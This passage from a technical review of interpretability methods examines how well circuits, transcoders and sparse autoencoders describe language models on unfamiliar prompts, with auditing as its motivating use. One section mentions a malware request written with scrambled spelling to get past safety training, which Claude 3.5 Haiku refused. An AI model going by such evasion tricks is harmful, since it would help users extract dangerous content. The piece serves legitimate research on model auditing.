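Swapped inputs also make a test on changed prompts easier than it looks. When researchers test a circuit on a new sentence format, the full model computes the replacement values from a near-copy of the prompt in that same format. The circuit therefore receives the full model's own processing of the unfamiliar format. It also can't run without the full model, so an auditor cannot use it as a predictor that takes less compute. Averages from the original prompts would avoid this, but they would come from the wrong kind of sentence.

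Researchers can also choose to ablate whole components or single edges. The hand-built circuit for the name task consists of edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole heads. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing the same circuits. One kept only the selected edges, and the other kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The second test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restored many edges that the discovery method had discarded.

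### The faithfulness score and where it breaks

Written out, the logit-margin score for a circuit $C$ in a full model $G$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit margin and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 3.5, the empty circuit by 0.5 and the circuit by 2.9. The circuit then scores $(2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 0.8$, which researchers read as recovering 80% of the behaviour.

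The score can go above 1, like the 1.486 on the name task, because a circuit can leave out components that push the model towards the wrong answer. The circuit in the example would score 1.2 with a margin of 4.1, and −0.1 with a margin of 0.2. Of the 817 scores that Rai and colleagues list, 125 are below 0 or above 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49.

The score is also unstable when the full model hardly does better than the empty circuit. If their margins are 0.6 and 0.5, a circuit with a margin of 0.7 scores 2.0. Changing the circuit's margin by 0.05 then moves the score by 0.5, compared with less than 0.02 in the first example. This happened when Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, which object was in a box of a given colour. The model was right only 57% of the time with two boxes to choose from. The circuit found on these prompts scored 0.57 on them, and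 a circuit from another version of the task scored 2.49. They excluded this comparison because resampling the test prompts could move the score by about 1.2.

The target model may do worse on unfamiliar prompts, which would bring its margin closer to the empty circuit's. The score may therefore be least reliable on the inputs where an auditor most wants it.

### Testing circuits on 136 pairs of task variants

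Rai and colleagues also ran the most systematic of these tests of circuits on changed prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant keeps the task but changes the number of items, the wording or word order, or the kind of thing the prompt mentions. The tasks were the name task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists objects in labelled boxes and the model must say what one of them contains.

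The study used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks on which a model performed too poorly. For each variant, it extracted a circuit from 600 prompts and tested that circuit on 200 others. It then compared pairs of variants that differ in only one respect. A circuit from one variant counts as transferring to another unless it scores lower there than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

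Rai and colleagues measured the effect of chance by drawing two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts and scoring the same circuit on both, 2,000 times. The *noise floor* is the 95th percentile of the differences between the paired scores. Its median was 0.056, and it ranged from 0.013 for addition to 0.219 for entity binding. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.

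| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence continuation | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counted singly, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. Most of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mainly describe that task.

The biggest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight came from changing which box the question was about. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the contents of one box from a list of eight. On questions about the last box, the circuit extracted from such questions scored 0.93, while the circuit extracted from questions about the first box scored 0.27. (For the first-box circuit on its own prompts, the paper's main text gives 0.93 but the detailed results give 0.80.) The first-box circuit scored between 0.68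 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh boxes, so most of the loss occurs at the last box. The last-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, so there was no drop in that direction.

The score of 1.22 counts as a successful transfer, although it overshoots the target, because the test penalises only scores that are too low. The test can therefore fail the circuit that is closer to the target. On questions about the third box, the last-box circuit scored 0.96 and the third-box circuit 1.08, and the last-box circuit failed although it was closer to the target's score of 1. This pair is one of the seven in which neither circuit transfers. Another of the seven is included because of a shortfall of 0.059, just above the noise floor of 0.053.

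The clearest failures came from replacing people's names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". Neither the name circuit nor the label circuit transferred to the other's prompts in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the label circuit. On names, the label circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The full GPT-2 small chose the right label 99.8% of the time, so, as with the nested brackets, the circuit failed on a change that the full model handled.

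Other studies also find that transfer depends on the kind of change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined a circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject in number. The circuit worked on held-out subjects and verbs and after most changes to the sentence, but not when the researchers added an adverb before the verb. Activations transferred from longer templates into the simplest one, but not from the simplest into longer ones.

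Circuits extracted from a single prompt are more fragile. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracted a circuit for choosing the verb form from a sentence about senators and tested it on one about teachers. On the second sentence, the full model gave the right form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

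*RESCUE* (2026) located circuits behind recurring reasoning errors, then ablated them and ran the rest of the model on rephrased versions of the same problems. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 46 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuits that caused the errors in the original wording therefore still contributed to them after rephrasing. This test does not show whether those circuits could produce the errors without the rest of the model.

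### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

A high score on a set of prompts may not mean that the circuit is one mechanism that the model uses for all of them. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal parts and extracting a single circuit from the mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit extracted from addition prompts alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one extracted from entity-binding prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit.

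It did so largely by combining the two dedicated circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Merging does not always happen, since with the plainer version of edge attribution the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. When merging does happen, it cannot be detected from the score.

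A high score therefore shows that the circuit contains enough to do the task on those prompts, but not whether the model uses one mechanism or several. This matters when the proportions of prompt types shift, because different parts of a merged circuit may handle different prompts, and someone who reads the circuit as one mechanism will expect it to behave the same way on all of them. The circuit may also lack a mechanism that is rare in the mixture. In GPT-2 small, a circuit extracted only from sequence prompts scored below zero on the name task, and the mixture had to contain about 40% name prompts before its circuit matched a dedicated one.

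Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first, then extracting one circuit per group. For each prompt, they mark the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution, compress this pattern to 20 numbers, and group the prompts with k-means. On mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the clustering did not use task labels.

Within a single task the method did less well. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transfers, it mostly put the two variants into separate groups. In four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two for a random split into groups of the same size. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than the random split. The researchers also set the number of groups themselves, because the method's own rule typically produced about ten groups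 where there were only two or three variants.

The groups also depend on the same attribution scores that the method is supposed to improve on. Rai and colleagues have no good way yet to assign a new prompt to a group, which an auditor would need to do under distribution shift. An unfamiliar prompt may not belong to any existing group.

### Different circuits for the same task

Circuits for one fixed set of prompts can differ almost completely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* extracted a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, compared with about 46 expected from random selection. Both preferred the right name on every prompt. After 20 such searches, the circuits were 99.6% accurate on average, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

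Prompt details that don't matter to the task can also change the result. Replacing the names in the prompts with other names changed which edges the attribution method selected.

Part of this variety arises because the accuracy test is lenient. A circuit counts as accurate if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, and three edges out of 32,491 are enough to do that 86.7% of the time. When the researchers trained the on-off switches to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the circuits became much more alike. The least similar pair shared 34% of their combined edges, up from 6.4% with the task-only objective, though most of those edges still appeared in only one of the two circuits.

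Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can still work on each other's prompts. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence of tokens, then its beginning again, and has to continue it. They varied how common the tokens had been in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open research models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges from one frequency band also worked on the others. In all the models except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

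They also swapped internal values between rare-token and common-token prompts. This should have disrupted the model if it processed the two kinds differently, but the model continued to work. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the methods correctly found two mechanisms. For the copying task, then, the different edges seem to be mostly a by-product of the search. The study could have missed very small differences (below about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model) and didn't look for differences at the level of token positions.

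Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts shared only 58% of their combined edges. The median overlap between variants was 54% when their circuits transferred both ways and 45% when they transferred neither way. Most of the structural difference between variants therefore appears even when the prompts come from the same set. The paper's noise floor doesn't capture this variation, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed. A second circuit from the same variant might score differently.

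### Circuit stability and generalisation

A circuit that changes between versions of a task might also be a sign that the target has not really learned the task. Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model that has really learned a task should use the same parts for every version of it. For example, a model that used a different method for each length of sum would eventually be given a length for which it had no method.

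Sun avoids the question of which edges to keep by keeping all of them with their scores, which he calls a *soft circuit*. He compares two soft circuits by how similarly they rank the edges, using Spearman's correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings. For a way $S$ of dividing a task into subtasks, a model is *circuit stable* at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

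where $c_s$ is the soft circuit for subtask $s$. The formula averages the correlation over pairs of subtasks, weighted by how common they are, and takes the worst way of dividing the task from a list that the researcher draws up. Rare subtasks hardly affect the result, which is a weakness if the concern is that rare inputs will become common.

The first experiment tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with one subtask for each of the 64 pairs of lengths. With a threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with it second, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%. Accuracy dropped sharply between neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as six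 plus six digits and six plus seven, but fell smoothly within a family.

In the second experiment, Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, evaluated logical expressions. Brackets make no difference in expressions that use only "not", but the model used different soft circuits with and without them, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The soft circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed about the same. A change in soft circuits therefore suggests a problem only if the model should treat the inputs alike, which researchers have to know in advance.

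The link to distribution shift is suggestive but indirect. Sun extracted soft circuits from the same subtasks on which he measured accuracy, so the experiments show that unstable circuits and poor performance occur together, but not whether instability predicts failure on untested lengths or formats. He also reports evidence that asking a model to reason step by step makes its circuits more stable, but he calls it preliminary, and it comes from random divisions of one dataset. Still, comparing soft circuits from two kinds of prompt requires far fewer assumptions than treating one small circuit as the mechanism, and an auditor can use a large difference between them to decide where to test further.

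### Why a transfer fails

When a circuit fails on changed prompts, it may lack parts of a mechanism that the target uses on both the old and the new prompts. More varied prompts and a larger circuit should then repair the failure. Alternatively, the target may use other parts on the new prompts. The circuit may then accurately describe how the target handles the old prompts, but whatever an auditor learned from it, such as that it ignores the sex of the people named, need not hold for the new ones.

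Several findings could be explained by the circuits being incomplete. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and any circuit transfers perfectly once it has grown to include the whole model. Transfer in only one direction was by far the most common outcome, and often seems to occur because one set of prompts is a harder version of the same task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit from prompts with three people scored 0.98 on prompts with two, but the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on prompts with three. The model probably uses much the same parts for both, plus some additional ones for the third person. It is hard to tell here whether the circuit is incomplete or the model uses different parts on the changed prompts, since a circuit that is complete for two people is incomplete for three.

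A change of mechanism is more plausible where neither circuit transfers. The names and labels are the best candidates, because the failure recurred in all three models and the grouping method separated the two kinds of prompt exactly. For entity binding, Rai and colleagues cite a study that found three interacting mechanisms where an earlier one had identified a single circuit. But the name and label circuits still shared 30% to 39% of their combined edges, compared with 2.6% for random sets of that size, so the target model doesn't switch to entirely separate parts. Two incomplete selections from one large, redundant mechanism could also fail on each other's prompts.

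Interventions on the target can help to show whether it has switched to other parts on the new prompts. One is to ablate the old circuit in the target and run the new prompts, as *RESCUE* did. The answers should hardly change if the target has switched and get worse if it still uses the old parts, though backup components can hide the damage. The other is the swap that Makou and colleagues used, which replaces values from one kind of prompt with values from the other at the same place in the model. Rai and colleagues rely on scores, shared edges and grouping for their seven pairs, so whether the mechanisms differ there remains open.

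Both interventions need access to the target's internals and a supply of the new prompts, and an auditor could also just run the target on those prompts. The interventions add evidence about how the target will behave on further prompts of the same kind, because a target that still uses the parts the auditor has studied is more likely to keep behaving as the audit described.

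## Learned replacement parts in large models

A circuit cut out of a language model is made of the model's own parts, which are hard to interpret. Researchers can also reduce a model by training parts that are easier to interpret and substituting them for some of the originals. They usually train these parts on a very large, varied body of text, so a reworded question may resemble that text even when it differs from the prompts used to find a circuit. But the new parts match the original model less closely than a circuit does, and the corrections that make the match exact apply to only one prompt at a time.

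### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a common form, which Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use in *At the Edge of Understanding*, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

for an activation vector $x$. The list $z$ holds one number per unit, and the function ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. Each column of $D$ is one direction of the dictionary, which its unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training looks for the values of $W$, $b$ and $D$ that minimise

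$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the *reconstruction error*. The second adds up the activations of all the units, so it penalizes every active unit and leaves most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researchers give up to keep most units at zero. Some of the autoencoders that Suresh and colleagues trained have 4,096 units for vectors of 512 numbers. To learn what a unit responds to, researchers collect texts on which it is active and look for what the texts have in common. Researchers usually call the units *features*.

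An autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point in its processing, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder works in the same two steps, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. Because it imitates the MLP's computation, it can replace the MLP.

Good test scores for an autoencoder are weak evidence that the target network uses the autoencoder's features. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. They also point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

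### The cross-layer transcoder

Researchers can train one transcoder per MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones. For layer $\ell$ it computes

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ imitates the MLP's output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder. Each feature has a separate decoder for its own layer and for every layer after it, so the imitation of the tenth MLP is a sum of contributions from features in layers one to ten.

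Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the reconstruction error over all layers,

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

and the second penalises active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c \,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, $c$ is a constant that the researchers choose, and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. Without this length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the decoders to compensate. Tanh rises steeply and then levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features, and a very active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one.

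The researchers trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, with up to 30 million. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku. The transcoders imitated Haiku less accurately, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the research model. Training takes a lot of compute but is feasible for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that the 9-billion-parameter version takes 3,844 hours.

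Features that write to many layers make the computation easier to read, because language models tend to amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. However, the copy no longer goes through the target's steps. In this example, the per-layer version also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the cross-layer version did not. If the target works like the per-layer version, the cross-layer version misrepresents how the target computes its answer.

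### The full replacement model and its 50% agreement

The full replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of those of all the MLPs. Attention works as usual, so the model can run on any prompt. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the target model's 50% of the time.

That figure depends heavily on which tokens the researchers counted. They drew short passages at random from a public collection of text similar to pretraining data, and kept only the tokens that the target predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy cases, such as the second half of a common word, and so lowers the agreement rate. If the target were more than 80% confident on half of all tokens, and the replacement agreed with it on 95% of those and 50% of the rest, the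 overall rate would be 72.5%. Keeping only correct predictions removes all of the target's mistakes, so the 50% figure is no evidence about whether the replacement model reproduces them, which the hand-built circuit for the name task mostly failed to do.

Errors accumulate in the full replacement model, even on ordinary text, because the transcoder receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on. In training, it received the target model's own activations at every layer. In the replacement model, from the second layer on, it receives activations already changed by its earlier errors. Its output on these is likely to be less accurate, which further changes the input to the next layer.

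Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured this accumulation in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written labels. A twelve-layer version correctly classified 61.65% of the images in CIFAR-100, a standard test set. Its accuracy was 62.08% when cross-layer transcoders replaced the last five MLPs, 54.84% when they replaced the last nine, and 51.12% when they replaced all twelve. The researchers had trained the transcoders on the same dataset, so the images were of a familiar kind and the unfamiliar activations came from the replacement itself.

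### Making the copy exact on one prompt

For research on a particular prompt, 50% agreement is too low, so Ameisen and colleagues use the exact local replacement model instead.

They first run the target on the prompt, $p$, and store three kinds of value. The first is the attention patterns. The second is the normalisation denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its size in range. The third is the difference between what each MLP produced and what the transcoder produces from the same activations:

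$$\varepsilon^{\ell}(p) = y^{\ell}(p) - \hat{y}^{\ell}(p)$$

The local model adds one such stored difference to the transcoder's output at each layer and prompt position. It uses the stored attention patterns and denominators as constants.

The two models start with the same token vectors. The first attention layer applies the stored pattern to these vectors, so its output matches the target's. The transcoder then outputs $\hat{y}^{1}(p)$, and the correction adds $y^{1}(p) - \hat{y}^{1}(p)$, which gives $y^{1}(p)$, exactly the target's MLP output. The residual stream after the first layer is therefore identical in both models. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the logits are identical too.

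None of these steps requires a good transcoder. If a transcoder always output zero, then $\varepsilon^{\ell}(p) = y^{\ell}(p)$, and the local model would still be exact, but it would store every MLP's contribution as an unexplained constant. The size of the corrections, rather than the exact match, therefore measures the transcoder's quality.

On a nearby prompt $q$, the corrections can increase the error. Suppose that on $p$ an MLP outputs 5.0 at some position and the transcoder outputs 4.5, so the correction is 0.5. On $q$, the MLP outputs 3.0 and the transcoder 3.6. The local model built for $p$ then gives 4.1 on $q$, which is further from 3.0 than the transcoder's output alone. The stored attention patterns also make each head read from the positions that mattered in $p$, and they don't fit a prompt of a different length. Ameisen and colleagues build a new local model for each prompt,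 which requires running the target on that prompt first. The method can therefore help explain an output the target has already given, but it can't predict the output on an untried prompt.

Freezing the attention patterns and denominators makes the local model much easier to analyse, because the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the corrections. Researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, in which the corrections appear as *error nodes*. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops there.

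Unlike the corrections, the transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they might describe general rules. Such rules are hard to find for two reasons. First, larger transcoders tend to have more specialised features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Second, features that are never active together can still have strong weights between them. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest weights linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. To address this, the researchers give more importance to weights between features that are often active together in a sample of text. The resulting rules depend on that sample, and a connection that has no effect on ordinary text might matter on an unusual prompt.

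Addition of two numbers below 100 is an exception, because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems and see every case in which a feature is active. When they had earlier labelled the features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For example, they thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

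Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

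The replacement score is lower because a path counts only if features explain every step of it. If features explain 80% of the input at each of two consecutive steps, they explain about 64% of the path. These scores are for a single prompt's graph, before the researchers remove its less important nodes to make it readable. This pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%.

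Neither score measures whether the target uses the mechanism in the graph. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed in the target. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72. This is a good result, but the researchers also froze the target's attention patterns, which, as they point out, almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on another will match the graph. The test is therefore demanding only for effects that pass through a third feature. The correlation also ignores whether a change was an increase or a decrease.

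Ameisen and colleagues also checked individual predictions. For "36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a number that ends in 6, it answered 98, as though the final digit came from adding 9 to 9. When they reversed the features for a number that ends in 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. In most such tests they changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest, so the tests could confirm a mechanism's general structure but not its details.

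The more general test, of mechanistic faithfulness, compares how the local model and the target respond to the same change at one position. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every further layer. The response's direction worsened gradually, but its size could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size, because the target's denominators would adjust to the change.

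Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on the direction of these responses and much worse on their size. Lower error on the training text therefore did not mean that a transcoder would respond more like the target. The test changes activations artificially, but changing the prompt also changes them, usually at many positions at once, and usually alters the attention patterns as well. The local model is therefore probably reliable only for small changes and a few layers ahead.

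### Two prompts on which the method fails

Ameisen and colleagues report prompts for which the graphs were of little use. In one, they asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the question and to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It did not show how Haiku had picked 1945.

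The missing step was in the attention. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to attend to the correct option and then copy its letter. The frozen attention patterns already determine which option to attend to, so the local model doesn't compute that choice. The researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial role. How they direct the attention is still partly conjecture.

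This example also shows that an exact match can be misleading. If someone moved 1945 to option (C), Haiku would presumably answer C, but the local model built for the original question would probably still answer B, because its attention heads would keep reading from the second option.

The second prompt was a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, presumably to get past the model's safety training. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

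The local model of this prompt still reproduces the refusal exactly, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. An auditor who checked only the output would find a perfect match, even though the method explains almost nothing about the words that led to the refusal. The error nodes at least make the failure visible, whereas a circuit's score does not reveal that a mechanism is missing. There was no such warning for the multiple-choice question, because the missing step was in the attention, not in an error term.

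### Agreement rates in other models

Later studies have used the same approach on other kinds of model, and some report agreement well above 50%. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied language models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family that store facts from a conversation and look them up later. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, they report that the most likely token matched in 98.7% of cases. The rates in the table measure different things.

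| Study | Target | Replacement | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | Cross-layer transcoder for all MLPs | Same top token, where the target was right with less than 80% confidence | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | One transcoder per MLP | Same top token | 98.7% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP with 12 layers | Cross-layer transcoder for all MLPs | Correct labels on CIFAR-100 | 51.12%, against 61.65% for the target |

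The choice of prompts alone can account for a large difference between two agreement rates. Mao and colleagues trace circuits on prompts that end partway through a fixed format. In one of their three tasks, the next word has to be "add", "update", "delete" or "none". A replacement model would agree with its target much more easily on such prompts than on ordinary text, where the next word is less certain. The rate also depends on how many of the corrections are kept, because keeping all of them makes it 100% by construction.

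Graphs with high agreement could still miss the features that mattered. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues switched off the ten features that recurred most often in their graphs for extracting a fact from a conversation. This changed the probability of the answer by only 0.004 more than switching off random active features in the same layers, an undetectable difference. In the task of choosing between the four words, the difference was 0.259. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models learn to choose what to do with a fact before they learn to extract it reliably. They caution that they examined only the MLPs, with attention frozen, so the extraction may happen where their method cannot detect it.

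Their features were still somewhat useful in practice. A method based on them identified which of the three steps had caused a wrong answer 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the record of the steps. The method also worked on other benchmarks without retraining, which is some evidence that the features remain informative on new data.

Chatzoudis and colleagues report accuracy, which does not measure how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original. Two classifiers that are each right on 61% of images might both be right on as few as 22% of them. When the researchers used transcoders only for the token that CLIP's answer is read from, accuracy stayed at 61.74%, but all the image tokens still went through the original MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders had no clear advantage in this study. With all twelve MLPs replaced, per-layer transcoders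 reached 53.89% accuracy, compared with 51.12% for the cross-layer version.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in several steps. Because image generation has no next token to compare, they judged the transcoders by reconstruction error and by whether changing a feature had the expected effect on the picture. In ten of these experiments, people labelled the pictures without knowing which ones the researchers had altered. This is a stronger check than the researchers' own impression, but the paper's graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, and each graph explains one feature at one step rather than a whole picture.

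Distribution shift also occurs inside FLUX, where the same MLP receives different kinds of input as the noise turns into a picture. Mazur and colleagues gave their transcoders the number of the current step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text half of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features, so training on all the steps was not enough by itself. For a chatbot, nobody can supply the equivalent information about a kind of prompt that has not occurred yet.

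### Reconstruction error on unfamiliar inputs

A transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the MLP's, and so make large errors on other text. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and matching every layer, rather than only the final output, reduce this risk, but they can't rule it out.

Suresh and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on text that was certainly unfamiliar. They trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories that GPT-4 had written and that they expected to contain no typing errors, then trained the autoencoders on the model's activations on those stories. The model read the text letter by letter, so changing a letter did not alter how the text was split into tokens. They then added one typing error per word to a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost in a straight line,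 and with an error in every word the sixth-layer autoencoder used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. They report that unfamiliar inputs often also raise the reconstruction error.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the language model itself computes when it is given unusual text. However, the autoencoder had not been trained on typing errors either, so it may need more features to describe unfamiliar activations. Both are probably true to some extent. Further training improved the language model more when it used the texts on which the autoencoder had the most trouble, which suggests that the language model is affected.

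To find such texts, they combine the two signs into one score for each activation vector:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error in training and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. A feature active on one example in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, and one active on half of them has a weight of 0. A high score means that the autoencoder reconstructs the vector badly, uses rare features to reconstruct it, or both.

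An auditor could use such a score as a warning that a replacement model is outside the range where it has been checked. The score also rises in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. But its second term treats each feature separately, so an unusual combination of common features raises the score only if the reconstruction gets worse. This limitation matters because the autoencoders in the synthetic experiments handled withheld combinations of familiar concepts badly.

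An auditor also cannot tell from a low score whether the target still behaves well. When Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and the number of active features rose. Both the target and its description had changed, so an auditor who saw only the rise in features would find it hard to tell which change had caused it.

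### Weight-sparse models and bridges

Transcoders leave the target unchanged and describe some of its parts in a different form, so the description may be an artefact of that form. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, about 999 out of 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow one by one without a transcoder.

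The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that still did the task well when every other part's activation was replaced with its average. For the quotation marks, one sparse model needed only 12 small units and 9 connections. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit sharply reduced performance on the task.

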